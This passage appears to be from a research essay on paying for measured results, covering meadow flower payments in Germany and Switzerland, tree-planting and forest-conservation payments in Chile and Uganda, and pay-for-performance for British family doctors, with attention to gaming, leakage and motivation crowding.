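The comparison was between two kinds of payment, so it does not show whether the existing scheme was good or bad for birds. It also can't separate the effect of the number of thresholds from the effect of the amount paid. If farmers earned more for reaching a higher threshold, some of the benefit may have come from the extra money, so a larger payment at the lower threshold might have achieved part of it.

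The bird records come from volunteers who choose where and when to watch. The method removes the effect of a general rise in birdwatching, but a rise only in the pilot areas, for example because more flowers attracted more visitors, could look like an increase in birds. Greater diversity can also hide losses, since a meadow might gain several common species while losing a rare bird that nests on the ground.

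The increase in birds suggests that some farmers had been stopping at the lower threshold and improved their meadows once higher payments gave them a reason to continue. But those payments may also have attracted new farmers, whose meadows were already rich or who would never have joined for the basic payment. The bird data alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A Swiss study offers more direct evidence. Swiss farmers can claim a payment for grassland that contains at least six plants from a list, and a 2014 reform raised that payment considerably. *The effect of result-based agri-environmental payments on biodiversity* (2025) used 20 years of plant surveys on randomly selected plots and found that biodiversity increased on plots that were just short of the threshold before the reform, but not on plots that already met it.

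The reform changed more than one payment. According to Wuepper and Huber, two agricultural economists at ETH Zürich, it also raised payments for prescribed actions, unevenly across farms. A simple comparison of plots before and after 2014 would mix the effects of these changes. Comparing plots on either side of the threshold reduces the problem, provided that payments for actions changed in much the same way on both sides.

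Plots far below the threshold also improved less than those just below it, according to *Result-based Agri-environmental Payments*, a summary of the research in the Swiss farming journal Agrarforschung Schweiz. Owners of plots far below it would have had to spend more to qualify. The whole pattern matches the theory of pass marks, which predicts that the money changes behaviour mainly among people who are already close to the threshold.

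Another possible reason the best plots did not improve is that a meadow that already has many of the listed plants may have little room for more. This is less convincing as a full explanation because higher thresholds did bring further improvement in the German study, although in birds and under a different scheme. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a single threshold leaves some improvement unrewarded and that farmers respond to this.

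How much a further threshold achieves must also depend on what it pays. Russi and colleagues report that Rhineland-Palatinate paid €190 per hectare for at least four listed species and €225 for at least eight. The second threshold thus added only €35, or less than €9 for each extra species, compared with an average of €47.50 for each of the first four. A farmer who had to give up a valuable early cut to gain the extra species would probably not bother. Baden-Württemberg drafted a scheme for 2015 to 2020 with one payment for four species and another for six.

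### Whether the listed plants stand for other wildlife

Most of these schemes count plants because plants stay where they are. A bird may nest in one field and feed in another, so a farmer who does everything right can lose a payment because of what the neighbours do. Some schemes count birds despite this risk. *Implementing result-based agri-environmental payments by means of modelling* (2019) lists one in Schleswig-Holstein that counts breeding birds and their clutches of eggs, and a Dutch one that counts nests. It also lists an earlier Dutch scheme that set targets of 10, 15 or 20 grassland species in a square plot of 25 m². This kind of count credits farmers for many more plants than a short list of flowers does.

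An official evaluation of farm policy in Baden-Württemberg judged the flower list a robust and practical way to classify grassland. That supports using the list to decide which meadows are species-rich today, but it doesn't establish that other wildlife benefits when a farmer adds another listed flower to earn a payment. Listed flowers and insects might both be common in old hay meadows because of decades of gentle management, in which case adding one more flower might do little for the insects. The same problem arose above with accuracy and security.

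The Lower Saxony study is useful because it traces a change in birds to a change in the payment, which would be hard to do with a survey that only found more birds in meadows with more flowers. The study does not settle whether insects or unlisted plants also gained.

In England, officials chose a different indicator for each goal. Natural England's *Piloting results-based payments for agri-environment schemes in England* (2019) describes a trial that was one of a group of European pilots of results-based agri-environment payment schemes (RBAPS). Assessors scored hay meadows on the presence of desirable and undesirable plants. For wading birds, they scored the good and bad features of the habitat. They scored winter food for birds by the number of specified seed-bearing plants. They scored food for pollinating insects by the number of specified flowering plants and, from the second year,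 also by how much ground those plants covered.

Separate scores make it less likely that a farmer will improve a meadow for flowers and ruin it for waders. But three of the four goals concern animals, and none of those three scores counts animals. A plot can earn a high score for winter bird food even if few birds come to eat it. Mills (2021), in *Developing payment by results approaches*, reports on the arable part of the trial, where researchers counted the plants or seed heads of specified species in small sample squares. This measure of food is fairer to farmers because they can influence the food supply far more easily than the number of birds that arrive in winter, but the payer still has to check separately whether more food leads to more birds.

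### The case for paying by result

Supporters of result-based payments, who do not usually claim that a list of flowers captures everything, argue that payments for prescribed actions also narrow what farmers do and often achieve less. A farmer paid to mow after a fixed date has a reason to do so even in a year when another date would be better for the flowers. Such payments also encourage farmers to choose the cheapest action or enrol their least productive land, whatever its value for wildlife.

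The record of existing schemes gives this argument some support. Russi and colleagues cite a study by Kleijn and others that compared 202 pairs of fields in five European countries, with one field in each pair in an environmental scheme and the other under ordinary management. The schemes had a marginal to moderately positive effect on biodiversity and rarely helped uncommon or endangered species. Most European schemes at the time paid for actions, so this is mainly evidence about the approach that result-based payments are meant to replace.

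Defenders also point out that failure is easier to see under a result-based scheme. If the flowers disappear, fewer farmers qualify and the government finds out. Under an action-based scheme, farmers may mow on the right dates for years and collect the full payment while the flowers die out. However, this advantage applies only to what the scheme counts, so neither scheme would reveal a fall in the number of butterflies.

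Their strongest argument is that farmers know their own land. Agrarforschung Schweiz's *Attitudes towards Results-based Biodiversity Promotion in Switzerland* describes a pilot in the canton of Zurich, running since 2020, that lets farmers choose how to achieve the result. Individual advice plays an important role, and farmers can still lose the payment because of bad weather. In Baden-Württemberg, 15 of the 17 participants told Russi and colleagues that they saw very little risk of failing to find four listed species if they kept farming gently. A scheme that required rare species, or many more species, would presumably be riskier.

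In Baden-Württemberg, farmers could choose their mowing date and fertiliser, but nearly all of them had to make a late first cut for the flowers to survive. The scheme mostly rewarded traditional methods and left little room for inventing new ones. At first the state also banned participants from making silage (fermented grass stored as animal feed), but it dropped the ban during the second five-year period after farmers objected. Farmers could then use the second cut for silage without harming flowers that had already seeded.

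MEKA-B4 attracted many farmers who had little to lose, including part-time farmers with other jobs and people with poor or steep land. This weakens one of the defenders' claims, that result-based payments stop farmers from enrolling only their least productive land. The flower test ensured that the enrolled meadows were valuable, but the low payment still determined who found it worthwhile to join.

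### Paying for actions and results together

Governments can also combine the two kinds of payment. *Incentives, Rewards or Both in Payments for Ecosystem Services* (Canessa, Venus and colleagues, 2023), a study of what German farmers prefer, treats this hybrid as a separate option. In practice, MEKA-B4 was usually a hybrid, because most participants received the flower payment on top of €50 per hectare for managing their grassland gently, or €100 if they also kept a limited number of cattle.

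A farmer who received €50 per hectare for actions and €60 for flowers earned €110, and 55% of that depended on the flowers. With the €100 payment instead of the €50 one, the total was €160 and the share that depended on flowers fell to about 38%. A bad year for flowers then cost the farmer only part of the income from the meadow. Russi and colleagues note the drawback that a smaller part of the money directly rewards keeping the flowers.

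The action payments also applied to all the grassland on a farm, whereas farmers could claim the flower payment for individual meadows. A farmer paid only for flowers might keep one meadow as hay and fertilise the others more heavily to replace the lost fodder. The five participants who kept cattle had a reason to do this, since they had enrolled an average of 32% of their land and made silage on some of the rest. A rule that covers the whole farm makes this harder. Nobody measured whether farmers in MEKA-B4 who received only the flower payment did intensify their other fields.

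A hybrid also requires officials to check both which wildflowers are present and how often the farmer mows. They can look for the wildflowers in a single visit between mid-May and mid-June, when most of the listed plants are in bloom, but checking the mowing may take several visits a year.

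## Payments for trees in Chile and Uganda

From 1974 to 2012, the Chilean government subsidised landowners who planted trees. In Uganda, a conservation charity ran a two-year trial that paid landowners to keep their existing forest. Both schemes left more land covered by trees than there would have been without them. But the Chilean subsidy also caused a loss of native forest, while the Ugandan payments roughly halved the rate at which villages lost trees.

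### Chile's subsidy for planting

Chile's military government adopted Decree Law 701 in 1974. The state paid 75% of the cost of planting trees, helped pay for managing the plantations afterwards, and promised never to expropriate the planted land. Chilean forest policy had long aimed to stop erosion on poor farmland and to build up a timber industry. Landowners earned the subsidy for the area they planted, regardless of what other species lived there, and they mostly planted exotic trees for timber.

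Stanford News (2020) reported on a study of the subsidy's effects on forests, carbon and wildlife. The researchers, who included Cristian Echeverría of the University of Concepción, used satellite maps of central and southern Chile from 1986, 2001 and 2011. They estimated how strongly landowners' choices among native forest, plantation, scrub and farmland depended on what each use would earn. They then simulated the 25 years 1,000 times with the subsidy and 1,000 times without.

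Plantations grew by about 1,266,000 hectares in the simulations with the subsidy and by 1,225,000 hectares without it. The subsidy therefore accounted for only 41,500 hectares, or 3.3% of the growth, because planting was already profitable on most of the land. The government paid $408 million towards 912,000 hectares of plantation in this period, an average of $447 per hectare. If we divide the same sum by the 41,500 additional hectares, each one cost about $9,800, or 22 times the average payment. (The researchers put the ratio at 30, which follows if the 3.3% share of all new plantations also applies to the subsidised ones.)

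Native forest shrank by 260,000 hectares with the subsidy and would have shrunk by 248,000 without it. The subsidy therefore caused 12,200 hectares of the loss, and only that part is narrowing in the strict sense. Blaming the subsidy for the whole loss would overstate its effect about twentyfold.

### Why more trees did not store more carbon

Plantations and native forest compete for the same land, and the subsidy made plantations more profitable by paying for them but not for native forest. Most of the loss of native forest came from owners who replaced it with plantations. Other owners planted trees on scrub and poor farmland, where about 3,000 hectares of native forest would otherwise have grown back.

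Native forests in southern Chile store far more carbon than plantations. In the Los Ríos region, temperate rainforest holds an average of 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, compared with 37 tonnes in a plantation. Replacing one hectare of this rainforest with plantation releases 109 tonnes, and making up for that would require planting about three hectares of bare land. In central Chile, however, some plantations hold more carbon than the dry native woodland around them. Planted area was therefore a good indicator of carbon storage in some places and a very poor one in others.

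It was a worse indicator of biodiversity. The researchers estimated from field studies that native forest sites have 14% to 41% more vascular plant species than comparable plantation sites.

The law prohibited some uses of the subsidy on land that was originally forested, but officials lacked the budget to enforce this safeguard and applied it loosely. In several documented cases, forestry companies and other landowners gamed it by turning native forest into farmland for a time and then planting the land as if it had never been forest. In the records, this land looked just as good as any other planted area.

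To find out how much the weak enforcement mattered, the researchers ran a third set of simulations in which nobody could claim the subsidy for replacing native forest. The table shows the effect of the subsidy in each case, compared with no subsidy.

| Effect of the subsidy, 1986–2011 | Safeguard not enforced | Safeguard fully enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Plantations | +41,500 ha | +29,300 ha |
| Native forest | −12,200 ha | −1,700 ha |
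| Plantations and native forest together | +29,300 ha | +27,600 ha |
| Carbon above ground | −46,000 tonnes | +573,000 tonnes |
| Index of plant and animal diversity | −0.0016 | −0.0004 |

Total tree cover is almost the same in both columns. A payer who tracked only that figure would slightly prefer the subsidy without the safeguard, even though full enforcement turned a small carbon loss into a clear gain and avoided 78% of the harm to biodiversity. The carbon loss of 46,000 tonnes is too small to distinguish from zero, so the best reading is that the subsidy, as Chile ran it, increased tree cover without storing additional carbon.

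Even full enforcement did not eliminate the loss of native forest. Owners could still plant trees on land where native forest would have grown back by itself, because a ban on clearing standing forest doesn't cover that land.

These figures come from a model and are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers didn't know which properties had received the subsidy, so they assumed that owners responded to it as they would to any other increase in the profit from planting. The maps also begin 12 years after the law began. Local studies found widespread replacement of native forest in the 1970s and 1980s, so the effect over the subsidy's whole life was probably larger. But the model ignores the possibility that more plantations would lower timber prices and so discourage further planting.

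Data from individual farms show a similar pattern. In *Are forest plantation subsidies affecting land use change and off-farm income?*, Bopp, Engler and colleagues (2020) found that small forest owners in Chile who expanded their plantations with the subsidy reduced the area of native forest on their properties.

Someone who mainly wanted a timber industry might be satisfied with these results, apart from the cost. The subsidy looks much worse as climate or conservation policy, and many governments now want to plant trees for those purposes. Argentina, Ecuador, Colombia, Uruguay and Paraguay modelled national policies on the Chilean law.

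### Uganda's payment for forest left standing

The Ugandan trial avoided one of these problems because a landowner can't fulfill a contract to keep existing forest by planting eucalyptus somewhere else. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) evaluated it among 1,099 forest owners in 121 villages in western Uganda. Public lotteries selected 60 villages whose forest owners could join, and the other 61 served as a comparison group.

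A local charity, the Chimpanzee Sanctuary and Wildlife Conservation Trust, ran the programme from 2011 to 2013. It offered owners 70,000 Ugandan shillings ($28) per hectare of forest each year, and paid in cash at the end of the year if they had not cleared trees. Its monitors made spot checks for recent clearing. The average owner had about two hectares and could earn $56 a year, which was 5% of average household income or 16% of the median.

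Only 32% of eligible owners joined. Most of those who didn't said they hadn't heard of the programme or didn't know what it was about, and some feared that the contract was a trick to take their land. The charity was satisfied with how 88% of those who joined kept their forest.

Jayachandran and colleagues measured tree cover with satellite images sharp enough to show the loss of single trees. Over about a year and a half, tree cover fell by 9.1% in the comparison villages and by 4.2% in the villages with payments, a difference of about 5.5 hectares per village. Because a lottery decided which villages were offered payments, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a simulation can provide.

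Clearing fell by about half even though only a third of owners had joined. Perhaps the owners who joined would otherwise have cleared more than their neighbours, or perhaps people outside the programme also became more careful. The gap between the two fractions could also be due to chance.

In Chile, the government mostly paid for planting that would have happened anyway. Jayachandran and colleagues looked for the same problem in Uganda. They used the comparison villages to predict how much each owner would have cleared without the money, and found that owners who planned to keep their forest anyway were no more likely to join than others. The researchers calculated that if the 32% of owners who joined had been those least likely to clear trees, the charity would have paid nearly as much and saved no forest.

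The programme also paid owners to plant native seedlings, and this part did less well. Eligible households planted an average of 31 trees each, of which about 10 survived. A payer who counted trees on planting day would have recorded about three times as many as survived.

### Looking for trees cut elsewhere

An owner who promises to spare one patch of forest can cut down another. Conservationists call this "leakage". It is a form of narrowing in which the harm moves to land the payer isn't watching. The charity made leakage harder by requiring owners to enrol all their primary forest, so they couldn't be paid for a remote corner while clearing the rest.

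Owners might still have cut trees that the charity didn't classify as forest, or agreed with a neighbour outside the programme to do all their cutting on the neighbour's land. Jayachandran and colleagues measured tree cover across the whole village, so the 5.5 hectares are what remained after subtracting any such cutting there.

For trees outside the village, the researchers had to rely on less direct tests. The programme did not appear to work better in villages close to a government forest reserve, as it would have if people had spared their own trees by taking wood illegally from the reserves. There was also no sign that timber dealers had moved on to the comparison villages, which would have made the payments look more effective than they were. Comparison villages close to paid ones lost no more trees than those further away, and their forest owners did not report more visits from dealers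 than owners in the paid villages did.

None of these tests covers the rest of Uganda. The region sells timber and charcoal into a national market, so a small programme could shift a little cutting to many distant places without anyone noticing. Jayachandran and colleagues thought this effect was probably small in the trial, but warned that it could matter if the programme grew. They also reduced their estimate of the benefit by 10% in case they had missed some leakage nearby.

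The programme probably harmed villagers who owned no forest and received no payment. Owners who joined had to stop cutting their trees and prevent others from cutting them, so they patrolled their land more and restricted who could gather firewood there. Landowners in these villages often let poorer neighbours collect wood or cut small trees for building, and those neighbours probably lost some of that access. If the wider goal includes the welfare of the whole village, the payments narrowed it, and satellite images could not have shown this.

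The payments do not seem to have had a lasting effect on how owners shared their forest. Vorlaufer, de Laat and Engel (2023), in *Do Payments for Environmental Services Affect Forest Access and Social Preferences*, returned to the villages six years after the last payment. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, they found no lasting change in sharing, and norms in favour of it were stronger in the villages that had been offered payments.

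### After the payments stopped

The value of the Ugandan programme depends heavily on what owners did after the payments ended. Jayachandran and colleagues estimated that it delayed carbon dioxide emissions at a cost of $0.46 per tonne. If owners cleared faster than usual for four years until they had caught up on the clearing they had put off, the benefits were 2.4 times the costs. If they cut everything they had spared as soon as the payments ended, the ratio was 0.8, so the programme was not worth its cost. If they went back to their normal rate of clearing, the ratio was 14.8.

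Motivation crowding could produce an outcome worse than any of these, with owners clearing more than people who had never received an offer.

Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, tested for this in late 2019, six years after the payments ended. They visited 753 households across both groups of villages. Many owners had no forest left to protect, so the researchers instead let each person choose one of six packages of 20 tree seedlings, ranging from all native species to all eucalyptus. One randomly drawn person in each village received the package they had chosen.

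Eucalyptus grows faster than native trees and earns money sooner, but it uses more water and takes more nutrients from the soil. Nearly everyone in the survey could name at least one advantage of native trees. Choosing native trees therefore meant giving up some income for an environmental benefit. If the offer of payments had weakened people's unpaid motives, people in the villages offered payments should have chosen more eucalyptus.

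People in those villages chose packages in which 60.6% of the seedlings were native on average, compared with 57.5% in the other villages. The difference was not statistically significant. The two groups also scored about the same on a questionnaire about their reasons for planting native trees (0.787 and 0.783 on a scale from 0 to 1). People with higher scores chose more native seedlings, which suggests that the choice partly reflected their motives.

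This is good evidence against a large and lasting loss of motivation, but the study could have missed a smaller one, because it could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more in the share of native seedlings. Only about a third of owners in the paid villages had ever joined, and Vorlaufer and colleagues compared everyone who had been offered money with everyone who hadn't. If payments strengthened the motives of those who joined and annoyed those who missed out, the two effects could have cancelled out. Two years of payments may also be too short to change how people think about their land.

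Forest records are consistent with this account. Vorlaufer and colleagues cite a satellite study which found that the paid villages did not clear forest faster than the others after the programme ended, which is closest to the most favourable of the three assumptions about the programme's value. In *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, Kemigisha, Babweteera and colleagues (2023) compared 268 paid and unpaid owners in a programme in western Uganda. Paid owners cleared less while the payments lasted. Four years after the payments ended, Kemigisha and colleagues found no remaining difference in behaviour, although the paid owners still had the additional forest they had kept during the programme.

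So owners seem to have gone back to their old habits, as willing to conserve as before. We would expect this if the money changed their behavior but not their own reasons for conserving.

*No pay, no care*, a case study of a Ugandan scheme, drew on participants' accounts of their motives and plans and argued that their focus on payment could threaten the work once the money ran out. That worry is reasonable when a contract lasts longer than the payments, as it did there. But people who say they joined for the money may still have other reasons to conserve, and only a comparison with unpaid people can show whether they have lost those reasons.

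### How often payments weaken other motives

Few studies of motivation crowding in conservation have followed real behaviour for years. The 2023 seedling study cites 12 earlier experiments in which land users played games that imitated a payment scheme. Five tested for crowding while the payments were still running and seven within minutes of their removal, so none could detect a change that takes years to appear.

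The same paper cites ten studies of actual payment schemes. Three examined motives, attitudes or beliefs but did not establish whether people changed how they treated the land. The other seven examined behaviour or its results, and six of those found that, at worst, people returned to what they had been doing before the payments. Most of the ten did not assign payments randomly, so other differences between paid and unpaid people may have affected the results. Six experimental studies suggested that payments had strengthened people's motives or their conservation behaviour.

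Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled the experiments with land users in the first meta-analysis of its kind. They concluded that the evidence does not support the fear that payments crowd out conservation, especially after the payments end, but they doubted how well the experiments measured crowding and how far the results apply elsewhere. Foley, in *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, a summary for Monash University, goes further, saying that payment programmes are more likely to support conservation than undermine it. Games lasting an afternoon are weak evidence for that conclusion, though the Ugandan results are consistent with it.

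The design of a payment scheme may matter more than whether it pays at all. *Motivational Crowding in Payments for Ecosystem Service Schemes* (Akers and Yasué, 2019) reviewed 74 schemes and found more signs that payments had strengthened people's own motives where schemes gave local participants more power or offered benefits in kind. *From Local Lessons to Global Scale* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2025), a synthesis of more than 40 studies of conservation payments, reports from the same review that motives were more likely to weaken where participants felt controlled. These are correlations, and schemes that give people more power may also be placed in villages where people already cooperate.

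Stronger motives were not reliably associated with more forest or cleaner water. Innovations for Poverty Action still lists people's attitudes to nature, including possible motivation crowding, among subjects needing more research.

The evidence so far suggests that motivation crowding is a possible but uncommon problem in conservation. It played no visible part in the Chilean losses. Owners there would have had a financial reason to replace native forest even if their feelings about nature had not changed.

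### What separated the two schemes

One can't attribute the whole difference between Chile and Uganda to what each scheme counted. The Chilean subsidy ran for 38 years and attracted large forestry companies, while the Ugandan trial lasted two years and involved households with a few hectares each. The type of evidence also differs. But comparisons within each scheme, and a few results from elsewhere, help to separate the effect of what was counted from the effects of these other differences.

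Choosing an indicator that fit the goal mattered most where land varied. A new plantation helps the climate if it grows on eroded farmland but harms it if it replaces rainforest, and the Chilean subsidy rewarded both. In Baker's terms, planted area was a distorted measure. The Ugandan contract covered forest that already stored carbon and sheltered wildlife, so keeping it served both goals. However, the researchers measured only trees and households, so the trial did not show that chimpanzees and other animals benefited, though they probably did.

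A payer who wants several benefits from the same land can also pay for each one separately. Costa Rica's national forest programme began doing this in 2024, according to the OECD's *Scaling Up Biodiversity-Positive Incentives*. Owners receive about $40 per hectare for storing carbon and supporting biodiversity, and can earn another $30 for protecting water and another $30 for additional biodiversity benefits. The extra payments give owners a reason to care about more than trees, provided that officials can tell which land delivers each benefit.

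Even with a better indicator, participants can still move the damage to other land. The clearest evidence on how to limit this comes from Mexico. When participants there had to enrol all their eligible forest, instead of just the parcels they already planned to keep, deforestation fell by 41% and the programme became four times as cost-effective, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. The OECD likewise advises governments to consider enrolling whole properties. Like the German payments that covered all the grassland on a farm, this rule applies only within a property, so damage can still move to other properties.

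Chile's safeguard depended on enforcement. The two columns of the table differ only in whether owners could claim the subsidy for replacing native forest, and full enforcement improved the carbon outcome by 619,000 tonnes. Owners could get around the rule by farming the land before applying. Judging eligibility from old satellite images, rather than from what grew there when they applied, would have prevented this.

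The simulation leaves out the cost of such enforcement, which can be substantial, judging by the Ugandan figures. Of the $0.46 spent to delay the emission of each tonne of carbon dioxide, $0.20 went to landowners. The other $0.26, more than half the total, paid for monitoring the forest, publicising and administering the programme, and getting the cash to the villages.

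## Pay for performance in British general practice

In April 2004 the National Health Service (NHS) began paying family doctors across the United Kingdom for reaching targets, mostly in the care of common long-term illnesses. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, linked up to 25% of their income to 146 indicators. Many practices already kept computerised patient records, which also covered care that the scheme did not reward. Researchers could therefore check whether doctors neglected that care, without the costly monitoring that the Ugandan forest payments needed.

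### How a practice earned its money

*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) describes the scheme's original 146 indicators. Seventy concerned patients' experience and how a practice organised its work. The other 76 were clinical: 10 rewarded practices for keeping a register of everyone with a certain disease, 56 for tasks such as measuring blood pressure or prescribing a drug, and 10 for results such as bringing blood pressure under control.

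Each indicator carried a number of points. For most of them, a practice earned nothing until it met the target for 40% of the relevant patients, and it earned the maximum once it reached an upper threshold. Between the two, its points rose in proportion:

points earned = points available × (achievement − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold)

With thresholds of 40% and 90%, a practice that checked 65% of its patients earned half the points. A practice that checked 98% earned the same as one that checked 90%. In 2007 a point was worth £125 to an average practice, and a full score came to £31,000 per doctor.

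Doctors could exclude patients for whom a target made no sense, such as those who were dying or reacted badly to the drug. This protected patients from pointless treatment, but it also let practices raise their scores by excluding difficult cases. In 2005–06, practices excluded an average of 3% of patients from measurement targets and 13% from treatment targets.

The designers chose so many indicators partly to stop doctors from concentrating on a few tasks, which is the multitask model's remedy for measurable work. The government also wanted to raise doctors' incomes to help with recruitment. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) puts the average rise at £23,000 a year, or about 30%.

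### What happened to unpaid care

Doran and colleagues asked whether doctors neglected work that the payment scheme did not cover. They randomly sampled up to 4,500 patients from each of 148 English practices, 653,500 people in all. They kept 42 of 428 published standards of care, choosing those with usable records and little change in either the medical evidence or the way of recording. The scheme paid for 23 of these and not for the other 19. For example, it paid doctors to record the cholesterol of patients with heart disease, but not of patients with narrowed arteries in the legs. The researchers left patients with both illnesses out of the unpaid group.

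Most of this care was already improving before 2004, so Doran and colleagues fitted a trend to the three years up to 2002–03 and extended it forward. They left 2003–04 out of the trend because practices knew the targets by then but could not yet be paid for meeting them.

| Difference from the earlier trend, in percentage points | First year (2004–05) | Third year (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement | +14.5 | +3.9 |
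| Paid prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The first-year figures for unpaid care are too small to distinguish from zero. By the third year, both kinds of unpaid care were below trend, though still improving. In 2002–03, 46% of patients with high blood pressure had a blood glucose test on record. By 2006–07, 78% did, compared with the 91% expected from the trend.

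Results for unpaid prescribing varied considerably around the average. Drug treatment for osteoporosis ended about 13 points below trend, whereas doctors prescribed antibiotics for coughs and similar infections less often than the trend predicted, which is an improvement. Six of the ten unpaid prescribing indicators concerned drugs that doctors should avoid giving to certain patients. One of the six was the antibiotics indicator, and the other five stayed within one point of the trend. These figures give little support to the researchers' suggestion that a scheme which mostly rewards doing things may have drawn attention away from avoiding harm.

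### What the missing comparison group leaves open

The NHS introduced the scheme everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it to compare with. The whole case that the payments caused narrowing therefore depends on assuming that care would have kept improving at its old pace. The researchers' projection for 2006–07 extended a three-year trend by four years.

For some tasks that pace was very fast. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a glucose test on record rose from 25% to 46% in two years, and this increase would probably have slowed at some point whatever the NHS paid for. Six of the 23 paid indicators were also below trend by the third year. Doctors are unlikely to have neglected tasks they were paid for, so at least some of the projections were probably too high.

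Doran and colleagues tested their method by using the first two years to predict the third, and found only small errors. But the test looked only one year ahead, and an error in a trend grows with time. Such an error could produce the pattern they found in care that the scheme did not reward, with no gap at first and a shortfall later.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that doctors diverted effort from care the scheme didn't pay for to care it did. Diversion should be worst before practices have had time to hire, yet unpaid care kept pace with its trend in the first year, when paid care improved the most. Doctors may have worked harder for a year and then tired, or the scheme's reminders, which popped up on the computer during consultations, may have gradually shifted their attention. A modest narrowing of care is plausible, but the study can't establish it.

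### Why paid care stopped improving

Performance on the paid indicators levelled off after the first year, and Doran and colleagues offer three explanations. Practices may have begun to record care they were already giving, which could raise scores only once. They may have reached the highest level that was practical. Or they may have relaxed, because within a year most practices had passed the upper threshold on most indicators and could earn nothing more by improving.

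All three probably played a part. Five of the six largest increases were in recording whether patients smoked, which is easy to do and which practices could easily have left unrecorded before. Blood pressure checks for patients with diabetes had almost no room to improve, since practices were recording them for 96% of patients by the first year.

A natural limit is a less convincing explanation for smoking records. Practices had an up-to-date record for 81% of patients with high blood pressure in both the first and third years. Almost a fifth of these patients still lacked one, far more than the roughly 3% whom doctors typically excluded from such targets. It looks more as if practices stopped improving once they reached the threshold, although the study did not examine whether their scores clustered there.

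### Emergency admissions and deaths

The NHS wanted fewer people to become seriously ill, and a recorded blood pressure reading is only an indirect measure of that. *Effect of a national primary care pay for performance scheme* (Harrison, Dusheiko and colleagues, 2014) examined emergency hospital admissions among the patients of 6,975 English practices from 1998–99 to 2010–11. It concentrated on conditions such as asthma and diabetes, for which good care from a family doctor can often keep people out of hospital. The payment scheme covered some of these conditions but not others, such as dehydration and urinary infections.

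After adjusting for earlier trends, admissions for the paid conditions were 2.7% lower than for the unpaid ones in the first year, and 8.0% lower by the seventh. The researchers estimate that this amounted to 53,000 fewer admissions a year and a saving of about £92.5 million, while the whole scheme cost about £1 billion.

A gap like this could also appear if doctors neglected the unpaid conditions and more of those patients ended up in hospital. Harrison and colleagues therefore also compared admissions for the paid conditions with admissions that family doctors can do little to prevent. By the seventh year, admissions for the paid conditions were 10.9% lower than this second group, relative to trend. Subtracting the first gap from this one shows that admissions for the unpaid conditions were also about 3% lower than the second group, relative to trend, whereas neglect would have made them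 higher.

Harrison and colleagues doubt that the scheme alone caused the fall in admissions. The care it paid for improved modestly, and mostly in measurement, which is unlikely to keep people out of hospital within months. Heart disease and stroke accounted for half of the admissions for conditions covered by the scheme, and the NHS was already opening rapid-access chest pain clinics and issuing new guidelines for both. A new four-hour limit on waiting in emergency departments also led hospitals to admit thousands of people they would otherwise have sent home, and may have affected some conditions more than others. The researchers think the payments may have prompted doctors to follow earlier guidelines more closely, which would be a positive spillover.

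The gap seems to have lasted. Santos, Rice and Gravelle (2020), in *Patterns of emergency admissions for ambulatory care sensitive conditions*, found that between 2004 and 2017, age- and sex-adjusted admissions rose by 4.7% for preventable conditions as a whole but fell by 20% for conditions in the scheme. These figures don't account for earlier trends, so they are weak evidence about cause.

Deaths are an even closer measure of the wider goal. According to a 2025 review in the medical journal The BMJ, deaths from the illnesses covered by the scheme did not fall faster than expected from a matched set of other countries.

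### The 2025 review, and what happened when payments stopped

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest assessment of the scheme so far. It found 30 suitable studies and pooled the 11 that had at least three measurements before and three after a change in payment. After one year, the median paid indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its earlier trend. After three years it was only 0.7 points above, and 32 of 72 indicators had not improved on their trend. The researchers could not calculate a three-year effect for some other indicators because the earlier trend, if continued, would have exceeded 100% of patients receiving the care.

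The review also reports that, after three years, care that never earned payments was a median of 1.9 points below trend. That figure comes entirely from the 19 unpaid indicators in the 2011 study, so it isn't independent evidence of narrowing.

The NHS later dropped many indicators, and Scotland abandoned the scheme's payments in 2016. Across 31 indicators that lost their payment, recorded care fell by a median of 10.7 points in the first year and was 12.8 points down after three. This is better evidence of cause than the figures for the scheme's introduction, because recorded care had been steady before the payments stopped and the result therefore depends much less on guessing how a trend would have continued. England continued to pay, so it also provided a comparison group for Scotland. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) compared 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones in *Estimated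 impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, and Ho and colleagues included the results in their pooled analysis.

Some of the fall was probably in paperwork, which makes it harder to say how much care patients lost. Complex tasks such as foot checks for people with diabetes fell by a median of 46 points after three years, but drug treatments and vaccinations fell by less than three points. Prescribing on a computer leaves a record whether or not anyone pays for it, whereas a foot check can easily go unrecorded. Blood pressure control also appeared to get much worse, but the scheme counts a missing reading as a failure.

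For 14 sets of indicators, the review could compare the effect of starting a payment with the effect of ending it. After three years, the typical gain was 1.4 points and the typical loss 3.9. Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation to maintain quality, an effect called motivation crowding. But the two figures have different baselines. Suppose that care stood at 60% before the scheme and would have risen to 78% on its existing trend, but reached 80% with the payments. The measured gain is two points. If care then falls to 72% when the payments end, the measured loss is eight points, although patients are still better off than they were at the start. We can tell whether they are worse off than they would have been without the scheme only if we trust the projected 78%.

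Some payments ended without any visible harm. Kontopantelis and colleagues used the records of 644 practices to follow eight indicators that the NHS dropped in 2006 and 2011. Performance on most of them hardly changed. For example, 91.1% of patients taking lithium, a psychiatric drug that is toxic at high doses, had a blood test for it on record in 2005–06, and 92.5% did six years later. However, practices still earned money indirectly or in part for all eight tasks. A practice still had to measure blood pressure, for instance, to be paid for controlling it.

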